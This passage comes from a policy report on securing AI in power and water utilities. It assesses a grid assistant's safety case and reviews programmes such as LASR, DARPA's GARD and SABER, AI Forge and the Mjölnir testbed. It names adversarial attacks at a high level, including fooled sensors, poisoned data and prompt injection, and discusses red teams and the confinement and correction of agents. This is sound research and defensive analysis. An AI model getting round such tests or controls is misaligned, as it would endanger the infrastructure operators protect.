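| The assessment covers the losses that matter | List of losses and hazards | Control and safety engineers, operators, neighbouring grids | A failure may spread through a connection that nobody listed |
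| Tampering with a source is expensive | Access review and penetration test | Security engineers and the vendor | The utility can't inspect all of the vendor's systems |
| The assistant seldom gives dangerous advice | Adaptive tests on the open routes | Machine learning researchers | Attacks improve, and the vendor may change the model |
| Operators reject most dangerous advice | Simulator exercises | Human-factors specialists and operators | People may be more alert when they know they are being tested |
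| The load calculation is independent | Design review and attempts to fool both | Safety and security engineers | They may share data in a way that nobody noticed |
| The fallback works within 10 minutes | Timed drills | Operators and control engineers | Several alarms may arrive at once |
| Somebody may switch the assistant off | Written procedure and contract | Managers and lawyers | The vendor may be slow to respond at night |

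If the team excludes tickets, feeds live measurements to the load calculation and installs the fallback, this case might support using the assistant to plan maintenance. The team would first have to repeat the tests with altered manuals, because the 40 percent figure applies only to tickets. The case wouldn't support using the assistant in emergencies, when operators may have to act before anyone can check the advice. The team would have to reassess the affected claims if it adopted a new version of the model or added a new source of documents.

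### What could go wrong with the assessment itself

The obvious objection to a joint assessment is its cost. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If the engineers worked half-time, the pilot took about five months of one person's work, which seems a good return for Google. But it didn't assess a physical plant or deal with attackers, and assessing a grid assistant requires people from several more professions.

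A utility can reduce the cost of a joint assessment by starting with its worst loss, since STPA doesn't require analyzing everything at once. Vendors could also run the attack tests that are the same for every customer. SAMD generated its results in just over three minutes at most, but somebody still has to remove the wrong ones. A model that only forecasts next month's water bills probably doesn't need a joint assessment.

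A tidy argument can also create false confidence. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. Readers may also forget that a figure such as one in 500 came from a simulator exercise with a few operators. The people who built the argument are poorly placed to find its flaws, so someone else should try to break it. It also helps to write down in advance what would make the team withdraw each claim. If a drill takes 11 minutes, for example, the claim about the fallback fails, even if the rest of the case looks good.

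Finally, results from different sites may not be comparable. If another grid operator waits 20 minutes before switching, the same 14-minute response passes there without any automatic fallback. Both verdicts are correct, but a regulator who counted passes and failures would learn little about which assistant was better. Existing measures don't solve this. *AI Cybersecurity*, from the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at Oxford, describes a draft measure of AI cybersecurity readiness, but the measure assesses countries, not individual plants.

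In the 2025 version of their paper, Raff and colleagues call for benchmark threat models that apply more closely to real use. Utilities could use such a model to give every grid assistant the same attack test, with the same access, number of attempts and definition of success. They could then add a local assessment of losses, authority and response times. Regulators could compare the test scores directly but would have to read each local assessment to judge whether an assistant was fit for that site.

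## What have cross-disciplinary programmes done, and has it helped?

Few utilities could afford to bring together all the people needed for a joint assessment, so governments have funded laboratories, testbeds and meetings that connect the disciplines. A programme is most likely to help a waterworks if infrastructure operators helped choose its questions, its results were tested in a working plant or a realistic copy, and practice changed afterwards. Most programmes publish a lot about their activities but very little about whether practice changed.

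### The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research

The British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference in November 2024. According to LASR (2024), the laboratory started with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund. The government expects this money to attract more from industry.

LASR is a partnership of several organisations, and its *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes what each partner does. Queen's University Belfast develops and demonstrates AI-based security technology with companies, and the Alan Turing Institute does research for national security. Plexal, a London innovation company, deals with industry. At the University of Oxford, five departments support a first group of ten doctoral students, and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre studies AI supply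 chains and how well prepared countries are. The partners' descriptions cover cybersecurity, AI and data science, but none mentions functional safety.

Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security* gives operators a way to influence LASR's research by inviting industry to submit specific difficulties with adopting AI and real examples of vulnerabilities. The invitation isn't evidence that any water or power company has responded, or that a response has changed what LASR studies.

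LASR's most relevant event for infrastructure was a workshop in London on 22 May 2025. Plexal's *Securing Critical National Infrastructure from AI Cyber Risks* says it would cover attackers' use of AI and the risks of putting AI into infrastructure, such as the platforms that balance electricity supply and demand. The organisers were especially interested in AI other than language models. This was sensible because the models that forecast demand or monitor sensors are usually not language models and get less public attention.

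The workshop lasted three hours and had 28 attendees, which left at most about six minutes for each to speak, before subtracting the opening talk by a Microsoft policy director. Plexal said it would share the findings with attendees. A waterworks that didn't get a place can't learn much from the event, and outsiders can't judge whether it was useful, though there is a good reason not to publish a list of weak points in the national grid.

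LASR also supports small companies that develop security products. Its first programme, LASR Validate, ran in 2025, and Plexal has run an eight-week, Cisco-sponsored call for ideas on supply-chain security. Eight weeks may be enough to build a demonstration, but it is probably too short for a trial in a water plant, where engineers might wait months for the next planned outage.

### From GARD to SABER

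In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme on attacks against AI. DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's model classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Defences at the time mostly worked against particular attacks that their designers had chosen in advance, and DARPA wanted defences that worked against broad categories of attack.

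GARD also tried to change how researchers test defences. DARPA complains in *GARD* that robustness tests often rely on "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security". Security engineers make much the same complaint about testing within a fixed epsilon. GARD's researchers were instead to test defences in scenarios, describing a situation and an attacker before measuring anything.

GARD's participants included IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, MITRE and Two Six Technologies. They released several free tools. Armory is a virtual testbed for repeating the same evaluation on different defences. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contains attacks and defences that developers can run on their own models. Google contributed a set of "test dummies", each representing a common approach to defence, which researchers can study before they evaluate a new defence. The toolbox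 already existed before GARD, as DARPA (2021) acknowledges, and the programme improved it.

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. By then, DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. IBM later worked with a programme in that office to adapt the toolbox for military uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. This is good evidence that GARD's work reached the people who test military AI, but not that the AI became harder to attack.

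The tools are free, so a utility or its vendor could also use them if they knew about them. None of the practitioners in Mink and colleagues' 2023 study knew of any defences in the software libraries they used. DARPA announced GARD's tools in December 2021, but some of the interviews may have taken place before then, and a data scientist at a commercial company has little reason to read DARPA's news.

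DARPA's next programme was Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers usually test attacks under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, and nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings. The risks to AI already in military use therefore remained "largely unknown", evidently even after five years of work on defences.

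SABER aims to build one red team out of several kinds of specialist. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told an applicant that a team with only cyber skills would be competitive, even without people who could make physical objects that fool a model, because the agency would combine the winning applicants. Sinha and colleagues recommended a similar approach when they compared AI and cyber red teams.

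The combined team will attack a ground vehicle that uses cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone that uses ordinary and thermal cameras. It will have to consider effects on several sensors, since fooling one camera may achieve nothing if another sensor still works. DARPA will also vary how much the team knows about each system, to see how much difference access makes. A similar test on a plant's anomaly detector would be useful, because published attacks often assume more access than outsiders have.

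AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, reports that SABER should last about two years in four stages, with most of that time spent building the team and its tools and carrying out assessments. The published plans cover vehicles, not plants such as waterworks. Drones and waterworks both rely on sensors to control something physical, but testers can't risk a town's drinking water the way they can risk crashing a drone.

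### AI Forge and its fifteen challenges

AI Forge is a newer and broader programme. DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. University teams will do the research, using computing power and models from the companies that build the most advanced AI.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out fifteen research challenges in three groups. The challenges came largely from a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies.

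| Group | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find what causes a model's decisions; trace slow-building failures without seeing inside the model; automate explanations; explain what agents do; judge AI's scientific results |
| Control | Make models recognise their limits and defer to people; record where components come from; confine agents; correct agents while they run; design tests that predict performance in use |
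| Adversarial robustness | Withstand poisoned training data; counter attackers who adapt; protect groups of agents; secure models that keep learning; create credible benchmarks |

Several of these challenges would matter to plant operators. Tracing failures without seeing inside a model would help a waterworks whose vendor keeps the model secret. Under the challenge on components, researchers would compare how two versions of a model behave, so that a buyer could see what an update changed. The work on confining agents includes requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions, which might suit a grid assistant that makes many harmless suggestions and a few dangerous ones.

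The challenge on models that keep learning shows why it matters who sets the questions. It aims partly to distinguish innocent changes in the data from an attacker's interference, a problem Shi and colleagues met when their detector began to treat a long attack as normal. DARPA nevertheless holds that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks, because a military system may need to adapt faster than people can retrain it. A waterworks could reasonably decide the opposite, because its process changes slowly enough to retrain the model offline, check the new data and install the result at the next outage. If water engineers had been at the workshop, they might have asked for an inexpensive way to check three months of readings for tampering.

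The programme's procedures also make it hard for infrastructure specialists to take part. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the forum's website, lists thirteen government sponsors, most of them military or intelligence bodies, but not the Department of Energy or CISA. The rules exclude national laboratories even as partners, although several specialise in protecting energy systems. A utility could join as a university's industry partner if the organisers approve.

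A Governing Council selects the projects. Universities submit a short proposal on one challenge, the council invites some of them to a "Pitch Day", and the winners have twelve months before they demonstrate their results to the council. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the paperwork and contracts. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gives an expected cost of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, with a cap of $1.5 million in the first round. Teams should normally release their work under permissive open-source licences, so a vendor could build it into a product.

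In August 2026, the website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes, so it is too early to judge the research. DARPA's *AI Forge* states the programme's hypothesis that this kind of shared early research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Adoption is fairly easy to measure, but faster adoption isn't necessarily safer. A utility would also want to know whether the AI it adopted had become harder to attack.

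### Meetings and seminars

On 20 and 21 April 2026, the US National Academies held a meeting on securing AI systems at NSF's request. NSF awarded $250,000 for the meeting and a paper setting out a research agenda, according to its award record, *EAGER*. The paper's brief, set out in the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, includes identifying where conventional cybersecurity models still apply to AI and where they fall short.

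The National Academies' agenda, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), included a full session on how to adapt established security principles, such as defence in depth and giving each user only the access they need. Other sessions covered threat models, agents and ways to measure security. The 31 named speakers and moderators came from universities, technology and security companies, and government research bodies. None came from a utility or a plant, though one moderator worked at Idaho National Laboratory, which does energy research. The high-impact uses of AI that D'Amico (2026) mentions in *Securing AI Systems* are scientific research, drug discovery and financial services.

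The National Academies still listed the paper as in progress in August 2026, the month the grant was due to end. A research agenda can't change practice by itself. It could change what NSF funds, but that would take years to affect control rooms.

Some smaller meetings have led to concrete results. The July 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, brought together academics and people from industry, and the joint paper that followed used data from a working phishing detector. Companies seldom share such data with strangers, so the personal contact probably mattered. After the Georgetown and Stanford workshop that month, the maintainers of public catalogues began adding AI weaknesses, as participants had recommended, although others were asking for similar changes. The white paper from the Turing Institute's six workshops in 2021 does not report a trial.

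A workshop at Idaho National Laboratory in August 2026 had a narrower subject, formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a system stays within set limits. A formal check always gives the same verdict, so it might provide a firm boundary around an AI agent, which may respond differently each time to the same request. According to the laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026), the organisers wanted the meeting to produce plans with "clear ownership", which is a good standard for any workshop because people can easily ignore recommendations addressed to everyone.

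### A testbed for energy models

The Mjölnir AI Testbed, a programme for the energy industry, comes closer to what a utility needs. The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched it in April 2026. Utilities, grid operators and vendors can upload the models they use for planning, operations or grid management, and run a range of attacks on them. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) says the results show how likely a model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how well it works when something else has failed.

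The testbed could provide the common attack test that regulators now lack. Utilities choosing between the same forecasting models could compare results from the same test, and a small utility wouldn't need its own specialist in adversarial machine learning. Many university projects fail because researchers rarely see the models that utilities use. The testbed could help with this too, because the owners bring their models to it.

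Its usefulness will depend partly on vendors taking part, because a utility can't upload a model that its contract forbids it to copy. A vendor with a weak model has little reason to submit it, but buyers could give it one by asking for a Mjölnir result in their tenders. The test also examines a model apart from the system it runs in, so it won't show whether the model shares a gateway with the control-room screens or whether operators have stopped reading its alarms.

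The launch announcement gives no budget or results for the testbed. Another US-funded project, STAISYS, aims to build realistic test environments for AI already part of energy systems, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*. If it works, engineers could attack a model and see how the attack affects the equipment around it, a capability that isn't in Mjölnir's published description.

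### Did any of this change practice?

| Programme | Did infrastructure operators help set the question? | Any trial in a real or realistic plant? | Reported change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR | They can submit problems, and a workshop was aimed at them | None reported | None reported |
| GARD | No; it served the military | No; a virtual testbed | Military testers have an adapted toolbox |
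| SABER | No; it serves the military | Planned on a vehicle and a drone | Only plans reported |
| AI Forge | No; AI companies and security agencies did | No projects by August 2026 | None yet |
| National Academies meeting | None among the named speakers | Not part of its purpose | None yet |
| Mjölnir | Not stated, but they can bring their models | It tests models, not plants | None reported |

None of the programmes has a clear yes in all three columns, partly because most of them are young. It would be unfair to expect a testbed that opened in April 2026, or a two-year-old laboratory, to have changed the water industry. GARD is the only large programme here that has finished, and it did change something for the people it was meant to serve.

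The clearest success came from outside these programmes, when researchers attacked Gmail's malware scanner and Google adopted their defence. Google needed no one else's permission, but a similar trial at a waterworks might need the agreement of the utility, its vendor, the company that connected their equipment and a safety regulator. A programme for infrastructure would have to bring those parties together, not just several university departments.

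The programmes report how many partners, students, meetings and tools they have, but not whether mixing disciplines improves the work. Testing that would require comparing mixed teams with separate ones on the same system. SABER could include such a comparison because it has the vehicles, the specialists and the different levels of access, but combining everyone into one team leaves no separate teams for comparison.

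A proper comparison would need more teams than a programme can easily pay for. Suppose five mixed teams and five single-discipline teams attack the same detector, and four of the mixed teams succeed, compared with two of the others. If mixing disciplines made no difference, and six of the ten teams were going to succeed anyway, the mixed group would still do at least this well about 26 percent of the time. A programme could learn more from the same ten teams by recording which weaknesses each one finds. If only the mixed teams noticed that the detector and its safeguard share a sensor, that would be informative even without a significant difference in the success rate.

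For now, the case for mixing disciplines rests on many examples in which one discipline missed something important. These examples show that an assessment needs several kinds of knowledge, but a utility could get that knowledge without a joint programme by hiring specialists one after another.

### Are the programmes too slow?

Critics can point to GARD, which ran for about five years. When it began, it focused mainly on altered images and sensor readings. By the time it ended, companies were selling language-model assistants whose main weakness was prompt injection. AI Forge has tried to avoid falling behind in this way by promising to revise its challenges every six months and limiting projects to one year. Even so, the forum had no active projects thirteen months after the US government called for such a programme in July 2025.

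Programmes that move more slowly than AI research can still help, because some results stay useful longer than others. A defence against one attack may be obsolete before anyone publishes it, but a method for repeating tests, or a person who understands both models and controllers, is valuable for many years. Plants also change slowly. A typical controller lasts more than ten years, so a five-year programme can deliver something before the plant replaces its equipment, even though five years is a long time in AI research.

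Shorter projects may even be worse for infrastructure. A twelve-month project at a waterworks with two planned outages a year could install software only twice, and the first outage might come before the software was ready. The team would then have one trial and no time to correct any faults. AI Forge's schedule suits research on a copy of a model in the cloud much better than research in a plant.

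### Are they too shallow?

A three-hour workshop can't teach a machine learning researcher how a dosing system fails. At best, participants learn each other's vocabulary and whom to contact, but they may only agree that the subject is important. Large partnerships can also be shallow if each discipline takes its share of the money and carries on as before. This could happen at LASR because it divides work among its partners, although ten doctoral students spread over five departments at one university might well end up working together.

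Still, even brief contact would be an improvement for many organisations. Several of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had never worked with their own company's security team. Meetings are also cheap. The National Academies' meeting and paper cost a sixth of the maximum for one AI Forge project, so a similar meeting may be worth the money if it leads even one such project to a better question.

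A more serious version of the objection is that the people with time for workshops tend to work for large companies, universities and government. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, the report of a 2024 workshop, found that differences in resources between infrastructure providers strongly affect how well they can adopt AI and manage its risks. It called for more support for the poorer ones, including money, data, staff and forums for communication. A small waterworks with one IT employee can't spare that person for a day in London, so a programme that relies on volunteers will mostly cover the problems of organisations that are already coping.

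Some people would go further and spend the money on ordinary security instead. If separating a small waterworks' office network from its controllers costs $15,000, the $1.5 million cap for one AI Forge project would pay for that work at 100 waterworks. This is a strong objection to a project that nobody ends up using. It is weaker against a tool that every utility can share, because the tool's cost per user falls as more utilities adopt it, while the cost of separating each network stays the same.

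### Who would make a career of it?

Cross-disciplinary work is also demanding for the people who do it. Machine learning researchers who need publications already have good reason to avoid trials in plants, and learning how a plant works leaves them even less time for papers. Plant engineers are busy running the plant and are unlikely to be promoted for helping with a thesis.

AI Forge's rules deal with some of this. Project funds can pay for someone to cover a professor's teaching, and for students, postdoctoral researchers and subcontractors. The lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project. But the funding lasts one year and a doctorate takes several, so a student would need other funding to finish.

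The chances of winning may also be poor. DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year, and each university can submit only one proposal per round. If half of the 129 institutions applied in a round and three won, about one in twenty would succeed. Departments would first have to compete within their own university, where a proposal that crosses two departments may have no strong supporter in either. LASR's doctoral places give a young researcher more time to learn a second field, though the first group has only ten places.

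Another approach is to train people in both subjects from the start. In July 2026, NSF announced the first CyberAICorps scholarship awards, to 14 American colleges and universities. MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* (2026) says that many of the projects will combine AI-enabled cyber defence with the security of cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. Universities have traditionally taught these two subjects separately. Students will also do internships and final projects connected with government and critical infrastructure.

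In return, graduates must work on AI or cybersecurity for a government organisation for at least as long as they held the scholarship. A job in either field meets this condition, so some graduates may not use both subjects. Local government counts, so a city that runs its own waterworks might be able to recruit a graduate. A private power company would have to wait until the graduate's service ended, then compete with technology companies that can probably pay more.
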